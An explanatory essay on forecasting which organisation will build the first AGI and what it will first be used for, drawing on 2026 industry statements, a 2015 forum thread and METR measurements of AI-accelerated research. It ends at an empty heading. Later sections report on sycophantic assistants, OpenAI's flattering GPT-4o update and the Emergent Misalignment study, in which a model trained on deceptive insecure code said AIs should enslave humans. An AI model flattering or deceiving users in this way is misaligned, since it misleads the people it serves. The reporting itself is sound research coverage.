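# Forecasting where artificial general intelligence will first arise and what it will first be used for

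## What is being forecast, and what would count as first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to build one, and its rivals are pursuing much the same thing under various names. Much of the public argument about AGI is over when it will arrive, but people also argue over which organisation will build the first one, what it will develop from, and what it will first be used for. Some think a careful observer can forecast these things. Others think that nobody can, that guessing is pointless, or that developers should have an answer before they build it.

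The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the companies trying to build it. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on the dispute over the term, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on automated arms production and technological risk, but almost nobody noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently around 2002 while suggesting a title for a book by researchers who wanted machines with general ability. By then, "artificial intelligence" also covered chess programs and spam filters.

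### Four questions about the origin

A full forecast of the first AGI's origin covers four things: who will build it and in which country, what technical approach they will use, which product or project it will come from, and what its driving use will be. The driving use is the one whose expected returns fund and steer the development. Knowing one of these four things does little to settle the others.

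A forecaster can feel fairly sure which country will produce AGI first and have no idea which company will. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, for example, are both American.

The technical approach is harder to predict than it looks. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, networks trained first to predict the next word of a text and then to work as assistants and agents. AGI might be a larger one of these, one with a new kind of memory, or something else. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman calls such choices details, so long as the system can learn and adapt. He also concedes that two years earlier his field would have said that models needed to take in extremely long texts at once. Letting them write notes in a scratchpad worked much better than anyone had reason to expect, so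 an insider forecasting the approach only two years ahead would have missed it.

A system's first use can also differ from the purpose it was built for. The chipmaker Nvidia built an agent system called AVO to write low-level code for its chips. *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (新智元, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the same system got full marks on the public levels of a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. Similarly, a company might fund its models by selling help with office work but use its first AGI for AI research. OpenAI already has what its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls an AI research intern (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

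Forecasting where AGI will first arise and what it will first be used for is separate from deciding whether anyone needs to know these things before building it. Someone could think the origin unforeseeable and still favour going ahead, or think it quite foreseeable and want to wait because they dislike what they foresee.

### Definitions, and how they pick the winner

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks. The definition leaves open how reliably the system must perform, which would matter a great deal to an employer. According to figures cited by 虎嗅网, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, can handle about 12 hours of work alone at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%.

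Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed a different standard in March 2026. They split cognition into ten faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive function, problem solving and social cognition) and compare a system with ordinary people on each. Current models beat most people at mathematics and factual recall but fall behind at learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations. Read strictly, the standard requires human-level performance in every faculty, which is close to what older surveys meant by human-level machine intelligence, a machine that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks.

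François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns something nobody has taught it, not the size of the model or the amount of training data. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, similarly argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn better. No current model is anything like that.

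Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, shows how much depends on these choices. Its 2026 version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in an unknown game on a 64-by-64 grid, with a few keys and no stated rules or goal. Between late July and late August, three teams announced perfect scores with systems called Tycho, VISTA and AVO, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For AVO, 新智元 reports, Nvidia left the model itself unchanged and added a memory that persists when the model's working text fills up, and a supervisor program that pushes the agent towards a new strategy when it keeps repeating itself. The score rose from about 30% to 100%. Chollet answered that the teams had beaten only the public demonstration levels, which he likened to finishing a video game's tutorial.

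AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, later scored Astra at 62.7% with the standard software that connects every company's model to the games, and at 99.9% with an adapter that keeps OpenAI's reasoning state between moves. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person.

Even if a near-perfect score on this test marked the first AGI, which ARC Prize warns against assuming, there would be four possible answers to who built it, depending on which results count. If scores on the public levels count, it could be either the makers of Tycho, who reached such a score first, or Anthropic, whose model played the levels. If only ARC Prize's own evaluation counts but the adapter is allowed, it is OpenAI. If every model must use identical software, nobody has done it yet.

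Other definitions move the date by years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from level of ability, so he counts the first language models as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow even though it is superhuman. If they are right that AGI has arrived, its origin is a matter of history and there is no point in forecasting it. Under a strict reading of the ten-faculty standard, AGI has not yet arrived.

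The people proposing definitions of AGI are also building the systems, as 虎嗅网 points out, so their definitions are hard to treat as neutral. The definitions aren't necessarily wrong, but a forecaster who adopts a company's definition may be adopting the one that makes its products look good.

### What people said in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were making statements that a casual reader could take for announcements of AGI. They disagree with one another, and some have made inconsistent statements.

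In late July, Altman said that the singularity, the threshold at which AI surpasses people, had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A month later he was more careful about AGI, which sounds like a lesser milestone. According to 虎嗅网's account of *Time*'s interviews with OpenAI's leaders (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*), he said that the company was not quite at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there, though nobody has measured that distance.

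On the day those interviews came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that AGI had been reached for many tasks, but that the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is. The words "for many tasks" matter most in that remark, because they leave out the generality. On September 8, after Astra's release, he dropped the qualifier and declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted this as his second such declaration of the year. The headline is unkind but fair about his financial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors.

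Brockman's remark comes closest to a developer's announcement of AGI. At the press briefing for Astra, he called AGI a fuzzy thing and said it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), a reporter then asked whether this was a formal declaration, and Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become closer to a mission or a spiritual idea. His closing words at the briefing were "Welcome to the AGI era." He told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself, or the next. At the launch he went slightly further, suggesting that people would eventually date AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts that suggestion with outside evaluators' doubts.

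AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, noted that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Nothing since then appears to have settled the matter. As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have formally declared AGI, and Altman's deadline is a few weeks away.

Anthropic may never announce that it has built "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and instead uses "powerful AI", which he expects in late 2026 or early 2027. If Anthropic built AGI first but OpenAI was the first to use the word, a forecast judged by who used the word first would credit the wrong company.

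### Why an internal system is hard to see

Altman's prediction concerns a system inside OpenAI, so it is difficult for anyone else to check. Companies finish models well before they release them. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022, and the company released it the following March. ChatGPT came out in between, running on an older and weaker model, and the public took that for the state of the art. If GPT-4 had been the first AGI, outsiders would have dated it about seven months late, and if a rival had released an equal model that winter, they would probably have credited the rival.

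The gap between internal and released models persists, and outside testers can only score the systems a company lets them use. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society sensibly concludes that one system's achievements are not evidence about another system. Live Science reports that OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

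Outsiders also cannot rely on the company to announce AGI, because its incentives to announce it or stay quiet change. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, provided that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI, but the agreement did not define AGI. According to 虎嗅网, the two companies tried repeatedly to fix this. In 2023 they added a trigger based on profit, reportedly around $100 billion. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the mechanism with fixed dates, 2032 for Microsoft's licence and 2030 for its share of revenue.

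Declaring AGI before that change would have badly harmed Microsoft, and OpenAI had to expect a fight over it, but a declaration since then would do almost no harm. Siegler concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term, and 新智元 argues that OpenAI needs an AGI to show investors before it lists its shares. The contract had also been the closest thing to a public test with an independent judge, but the trigger is gone, so the panel's verdict would no longer change either date.

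"First" can mean the first organisation to have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system, the first to announce one, or the first whose system outsiders confirm. These could be three different organisations. Two companies could also each have an AGI system for months without either knowing about the other's.

### Forecasts, resolution criteria and scenarios

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If the question is who will build AGI first, the outcomes might be a handful of named companies, "someone else", and "nobody by the deadline", and their probabilities must add up to 100%. A single result cannot refute a forecast of 30%, but people can check whether, over many such forecasts, events given 30% happen about 30% of the time.

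People can check a forecast only if the question came with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the forecast came true. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put such a question to Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The criteria require that someone has devised, tested and publicly announced the system, so a secret one does not count until its makers announce it. In late October 2025, the site's estimate was October 2027. Its estimate for a companion question that leaves out the word "weakly" was June 2033. These figures are more than a year old, but they show that changing the definition moved the estimate by more than five years, long enough for the lead in AI development to change hands several times.

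A third question on the site asked whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI, and forecasters gave that a 1% chance. This question is easier to judge than the others because it requires only a claim, but even a claim can be ambiguous. When Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered neither yes nor no, then closed with his welcome to the AGI era. A judge could defend ruling either way on whether that would have counted.

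Usable criteria for the origin would therefore need to specify a definition and a test, and whether AGI counts as having arrived when training ends, when the company announces it or when outsiders confirm it. They would also need to specify who gets credit when one company's model runs inside another's software, as with AVO.

A scenario, unlike a forecast, describes a course of events in enough detail for people to plan around, and it need not carry a probability. Adding detail makes the full story less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives one company a 40% chance of being first, an 80% chance that it would get there with a language model, a 60% chance that this model would come out of its coding product, and a 50% chance that AI research would be the driving use, with each figure assuming the ones before it. The full story then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or a little under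 10%, even though the last three steps each looked at least as likely as not. A planner may still find the scenario worth preparing for, but it is a mistake to take it as a prediction or to mock it for not coming true.

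## By-product of a profitable product, or built on purpose

AGI could arise as a by-product if a company builds a system for a narrower purpose, such as trading shares or placing advertisements, and keeps improving it until it is generally intelligent. It could also be built on purpose, by a project whose stated aim is general intelligence. A forecaster who expects a by-product should watch the most profitable software in the world, whoever makes it, while one who expects a deliberate project can ignore most of that software and watch the few organisations that say they want to build AGI.

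### How a product could become general

The by-product argument starts from the premise that a task that earns a lot of money attracts engineers, computers and data, and that the earnings pay for more of each. Google's search engine is an example. According to Fortune (2025), Google co-founder Larry Page put the company's revenue from search advertising at $80 million a year in 2000. By 2024 the figure was just under $200 billion.

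The money pays for improvements to the product. Early improvements tend to be simple tricks, but the tricks run out, and the errors that remain come from a lack of understanding. A search engine that only matches words fails when somebody phrases a question in an unexpected way. To do better, it has to model what the question means, then what the web pages mean, then what the person is trying to get done. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," Page said in October 2000. In a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), he reasoned that a system able to answer any question could do basically anything. O'Reilly's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that the search engine would have to become "AI-complete", a term for problems that nobody can fully solve without building a machine as intelligent as a person.

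After that, the argument goes, nobody has to decide to build AGI or have a theory of intelligence. Companies only have to keep releasing versions that each earn more than the last, and at some point the product can do most cognitive work, though they may still call it a search engine.

Its weak point is the middle step. An imperfect solution to a task can be extremely profitable even if a perfect one would require full intelligence, as Google's advertising revenue shows. Narrow tricks can also achieve much more than people expect. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that early researchers had hoped solving chess would lead them to the algorithms behind human-level intelligence. Instead, they found a way to search through a huge number of moves. A product can grow into AGI only if broader competence remains a better investment than the next narrow trick for years.

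### Eight candidates from 2015

On November 1, 2015, on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, hairyfigment (2015), in *AI origin question*, asked how AGI might plausibly come about if nobody capable were working specifically on AI safety. The post offered eight possibilities:

- an improved version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant
- a program that writes Google text ads people will click on
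- a program that does the same for spam
- a program that plays the stock market or otherwise maximises profit
- a program that makes viral music videos from scratch
- an artificial programmer
- a program that searches huge amounts of data for threats to national security
- uploads, which are copies of human brains running on computers

A commenter, Viliam, argued that the stock-market program had the strongest incentive to be general, using nanotechnology as an example. A program that writes ads, spam or videos needs a short, interesting story about nanotechnology, which depends on understanding human psychology. A trading program has to judge whether a company's nanotechnology projects are realistic or just nice-sounding nonsense. Since the stock market lists companies of every kind, the program has to do the same for drugs, mines and shipping. Viliam also cautioned that having an incentive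 to solve a problem doesn't mean the problem has been solved.

People in finance still make versions of this argument. Ron Minsky, who helps run technology at the trading firm Jane Street, calls trading "AGI complete" because every open problem on the way to AGI has some bearing on what things are worth (reported in Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*). Nazari (2025), in *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna, presented markets as a place to study and build truly adaptive intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh in the Datacenter* (2026) mentions an old prediction that finance AIs would be the first to become conscious, since they have the most computing power. Consciousness isn't the same as general intelligence, but the prediction rests on the same reasoning, that the breakthrough will come where the money and computing power are.

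The systems trading firms build count against the argument. Blockworks describes them competing on speed in the mid-2000s and, in the 2010s, on unusual data such as satellite counts of cars in shop car parks. Neither required a program that understood companies. Some of Jane Street's strategies still have to respond within 100 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel the length of a basketball court, and an advanced language model might be a million times slower. Jane Street and its rival Hudson River Trading now train large models, but they do so to predict prices, because the general models sold by OpenAI and Anthropic do that poorly.

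Trading firms could afford to pursue general intelligence. Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI lost $6.95 billion. If general intelligence were the best way to make the next billion from trading, Jane Street would have every reason to pursue it, but it buys better price predictors instead. One likely reason is that prices are poor training data for general intelligence. A share price can move for dozens of reasons at once, so a model learns very little about nanotechnology from it. Nazari also concedes in the abstract that markets expose how easily models overfit, meaning that they learn chance patterns in past data that don't recur.

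DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, had a chance to combine AGI research with a profitable product. It had a project to apply AI to trading and held exploratory talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. According to bdnews24 (2025), staff were surprised when chief executive Demis Hassabis didn't make the project a priority, and it eventually disbanded.

Several of the other candidates have arrived in reverse order, with the general model first and the product second. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would underlie a new version of Siri. Anyone who wants a machine to write advertisements or spam can use a general language model. The artificial programmer was the best guess on the list, but it too grew out of a general model. Developers taught language models to program, sold the result, and now use it in their own work.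 OpenAI expects AI systems that do AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years.

National-security analysis is harder to assess from outside, though no government agency is publicly known to have trained a leading model. Uploads look far off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons; a human brain has some 86 billion. Viliam had thought uploads might come first if hardware became enormously powerful while people still lacked a formal understanding of intelligence. Both conditions now hold, but developers found they could train a network on text without a formal understanding of intelligence.

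Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, had proposed virtual worlds as a different starting point in 2007. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) summarises the case that a young AI in a simulated world would spare its developers the constant trouble of physical sensors and motors, and that many researchers could work on it together. Goertzel wanted to build AGI on purpose, so he was forecasting that it would learn inside an entertainment product, rather than arise as a by-product of one.

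The nine years in the title passed long ago, but part of the idea has held up. Hassabis explained in a conversation published by McDowell (2026) that DeepMind began with video games because a program can practise them safely as often as it likes and the score shows whether it is improving. Its first system had to play Pong using only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months it couldn't win a single point, but eventually it won whole games, and by 2016 a successor was beating one of the world's best players at Go. These systems became superhuman at their games without learning to hold a conversation. Developers now use simulated environments to train language models as agents, but those models have already learned a great deal from text.

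### Why anyone able to do it by accident could do it on purpose

The main objection to hairyfigment's list came from a commenter, Manfred, who argued that if people know enough about AI to make one of these products generally intelligent by mistake, they also know enough to make an AGI on purpose. Manfred concluded that AGI would most plausibly come from someone trying to create it.

There is a strong argument that AGI will be built on purpose rather than arise as a by-product of a profitable product. The knowledge behind a product rarely stays inside one company, since researchers publish, talk and change jobs. Once that knowledge is good enough to produce AGI by accident, people who want AGI can apply it directly, without also having to run a commercial product. The accident could come first only if the company had kept its methods secret, nobody else was aiming at AGI, nobody recognised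 that the methods were sufficient, or no one else had the money and data to use them.

hairyfigment pressed the point about recognition. How did people develop that knowledge, and did nobody use it to make a lot of money before they could tell that it was sufficient for AGI? Manfred replied that most of the work would be done for the reasons people do most research, perhaps in universities, perhaps later in a government arms race. hairyfigment found this hard to believe. The people then trying to build AGI seemed like "kooks", with little support from respectable people, and governments usually tie even their strange projects to some function of government, such as weapons.

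The remark about kooks was already out of date as a description of the field. Hassabis had publicly named AGI as his aim in San Francisco in August 2010. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him pausing first, as if just realising what he was saying aloud. The business plan he took to investors that year was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He says that solving intelligence meant building AGI. The investors were confused, and DeepMind began with a couple of million dollars and founders who took no salary. But Google paid about $500 million for it in 2014, nearly two years before the thread.

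Less than six weeks after the thread, OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges and no need to make a financial return. It expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the pledged money in the next few years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

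### What the record of language models supports

Organisations that wanted AGI built many of the leading language models, as Manfred's argument predicts. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised its American rivals in January 2025, is an especially useful case because it came out of a trading fund, so at first glance it seems to match hairyfigment's fourth candidate.

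Trading profits paid for DeepSeek, but its language model didn't grow out of the trading program. The fund behind it, High-Flyer, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors by the time its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to Yu (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for quantitative investing alone, and that he had bought the rest mostly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He set up DeepSeek as a separate company because its models had no direct connection with finance, and he said it was going to do AGI. A year later, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, High-Flyer was still paying for everything and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money elsewhere. Caixin Global (2025) reports that other Chinese trading funds have since invested heavily in AI, partly for trading and partly for other uses.

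Still, the by-product view's central mechanism, in which a single task rewards ever broader competence, is close to how language models became general. Their task was to predict the next piece of a text. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, and found that one of its internal units tracked whether the review was favourable, which nobody had trained it to do. Two years later OpenAI's GPT-2, trained to predict the next word in text from millions of web pages, could make rough attempts at translating, summarising and answering questions.

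Viliam's argument about the stock market applies better to text than to share prices. People write about nanotechnology, drugs, mines and shipping, so a model that predicts their writing well has to pick up something about each. Text also gives the model feedback on every word it predicts, which prices can't do. Predicting the next word earns no money by itself, but OpenAI could spend years on it because it was looking for general ability and had no existing product to improve.

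Some of the ingredients were by-products too. Nvidia first developed its graphics processors for video games. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, a service Google already offered. Google had the design, the computers, the data and an enormous income before OpenAI had a product, yet OpenAI pushed the design furthest in the following years. This supports Manfred, but wanting AGI was not enough either. DeepMind had wanted it since 2010, but around 2019 it underestimated how much models would improve with size and fell behind for a while, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company.

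The deliberate projects also could not pay for themselves. DeepMind's founders sold to Google largely to get its computers. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said they had wanted to be the first company to build AGI, knew they were selling for less than the company was worth, and thought Google would speed them up. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI group, partly because even Google didn't have enough computing power for two leading projects. Hassabis now calls DeepMind the "engine room" of Google, and it supplies models to Search, YouTube and Chrome.

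OpenAI's original pledges of $1 billion would cover about two weeks of its losses in early 2026. GPT-4 lost money on the chips of its day, but selling access to models now makes money before the cost of training new ones. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that computing capacity costs roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from it. Developers can spend the difference on training.

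The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a similar arrangement in a story about a company. Most of the company earns money from narrow AI products, while a group called the Omega Team works on the general AI that its chief executive has always dreamed of. *AGI achieved internally* (2023) retells the story with real companies in the leading roles. Google and High-Flyer fit that picture fairly well, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't, because their product is the unfinished general system itself. hairyfigment had asked whether somebody would make a lot of money from the knowledge before it was recognisably enough for AGI. The people trying to build AGI did.

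A project set up to build AGI may change its aims if it depends on revenue from its products. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observes that the principles Altman published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI than the 2018 charter did, and more on power and the present. If coding or office work pays for most of the training, customers in those markets help decide what the next model learns, whatever the founders intended. The evidence so far suggests that an organisation seeking AGI will build it first, and that the organisation's products offer clues about what the AGI will be good at.

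### Whether the product shapes the goals

hairyfigment had a further reason for caring about the product of origin. The programs for ads, spam, trading and viral videos would all have formally specified goals, such as a number of clicks or a profit. In the long term, a machine could satisfy such goals without any human beings. In the short term, it would have to manipulate people to some degree. Its makers might not be alarmed to see it learning manipulation, since that would look like the program doing its job.

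Another commenter, TheAncientGeek, was more hopeful about an AGI descended from something like Siri, because customers choose friendly assistants and the market would already have selected for friendliness. TheAncientGeek thought this was almost an argument against building AGI in an isolated laboratory, which would throw that progress away. gjm replied that the market selects agents that look friendly, and that friendly-looking companies also sell personal data, unaffordable mortgages, and cars with defects they have decided are cheaper to leave than to fix.

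TheAncientGeek answered that people had made the harmful decisions in those examples, and that the software had been too simple to deceive anyone. On this view, buyers want an agent that takes their side. Sellers may want to rig it in their own favour, but that conflict is old and has known remedies, since a competitor can sell an agent that isn't rigged or a government can regulate. This is a fair answer to gjm's examples, but both remedies depend on somebody noticing that the agent is rigged. Competition won't favour friendly agents if buyers can't tell them from agents that only look friendly.

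Today's models allow a partial test, because part of their training works something like a market. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that people and the automated judges trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct answer. The five commercial assistants they tested all tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, much as gjm would have predicted.

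OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering that it praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. The company said afterwards that one of the changes was training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The episode also gives TheAncientGeek's view some support, because users complained loudly and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. But this flattery was obvious, and users might have kept giving a thumbs up to a milder form.

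*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, provides direct evidence that training for a narrow job can also alter a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was equally insecure in both versions, so the effect apparently depended on the assistant deceiving the user. An AGI developed from a system for writing spam would be learning from a great many examples of deception.

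No leading model grew out of spam, though, and the same model may serve as a programmer, a tutor and a companion, so no single product determines its character. Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave and train the models to follow them, and the behavior they choose can conflict with what sells. The product still matters because it affects what a developer rewards, and the person using it is not always the one paying. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers. TheAncientGeek's buyers could expect an agent to be on its owner's side, but people using a free assistant have less reason to expect this because they haven't bought it.

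## Whether AI research or ordinary work would be the driving use

The companies trying to build AGI sell their models to the public and also use them to build the next ones. Either use could justify the enormous cost of development. A developer might keep its best system in-house to build a successor if it expects its largest returns from AI research. If it expects them from ordinary work, such as coding, accounting and customer service, it would want the system in as many offices as possible, and the public would probably see AGI coming.

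### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the case for AI research as the decisive early use in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

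The argument explains why such a machine could improve on itself, but not how large the improvements would be or how long each would take. Good also started with a machine far beyond any human designer. The modern version needs much less, because the loop can begin while AI is only a useful assistant:

1. A developer's current model takes over part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
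2. The same staff, with the same chips, find more improvements in a year.
3. The developer trains a better model with those improvements.
4. The better model takes over more of the work.

When developers use AI to improve AI, progress accelerates only if each new model increases research speed by a larger percentage than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster. If the next improvement of the same size takes 30% more work than the last one, the developer finishes it in 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 87%, of the time the last one took. If it takes 80% more work, the developer needs 1.8 ÷ 1.5, or 120%, of that time, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the research.

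Nobody knows how much automating AI research would speed up progress. Some economic models predict that it would reduce many years of progress at the current rate to months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR added that significant disagreement remained.

### What the developers are doing

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, said the company had met that goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By "research intern", OpenAI means a system that works on clearly specified research problems while people direct it. Some of these problems would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would still work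 under human supervision.

OpenAI published figures on how its research staff use coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs on their own. By mid-August, the median user in the research organisation used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Until June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

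That last figure measures running time, so eight hours spent on a bad idea count as much as eight hours spent on a good one. Success rates are more informative. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said in late September that the company's models finish more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help, Constantin reports. According to OpenAI, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning, and people still choose what to study and decide which results to believe.

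Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same path. The company says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that with enough computing power this trend leads to a system that designs and builds its own successor. It calls this recursive self-improvement, and says "we are not there yet" and that it may never happen. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to get all the way there safely.

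Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expects research to be the main way AI benefits people, but he tends to talk about research outside AI, such as work on curing all diseases and "solving" energy. The company does use AI to improve its own models. In May 2025 it announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, had sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini, cutting the training time by 1%.

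### How much faster AI research has become

Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Research has not necessarily sped up as much, because coding is only part of the work. If someone spends half the day coding and half on work that AI can't help with, and every project needs both, even instant coding will only double the number of projects they finish.

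In July 2026 METR published a note by one of its researchers, Thomas Kwa, estimating how much faster research must have become for researchers to choose to produce the eightfold increase in code. He used standard economic models in which coding and other work can partly replace each other. The estimate was about 2.8 times if all code is alike, and between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The true figure could be lower, because AI may use twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, or researchers may be asking for code that wasn't worth writing before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept the conclusion.

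Asking researchers doesn't settle the question either. METR has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic acknowledged in a report covered by The Decoder. In May 2026 METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, partly for its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR's own survey that month asked about speed and value separately, because people can quickly complete many extra tasks that weren't worth doing.

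Controlled experiments, by contrast, can underestimate the effect of AI. They require developers to do some tasks without it, and the keenest users increasingly refuse to do so, or hold back the tasks where it would help most. METR concluded in February 2026 that its estimate of the effect on a group of software developers was probably too low for this reason.

The best measurement so far avoids much of this by looking at the models that come out. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have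 risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

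The result warrants caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

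Anthropic's statements don't resolve the uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up of less than double. The private version put the central estimate just below double and called it plausible that the company had already passed double. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

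AI therefore seems to be speeding up AI research considerably, at least at one leading developer. Whether this feedback loop can continue is less clear. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but also reported that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

### The case for ordinary work

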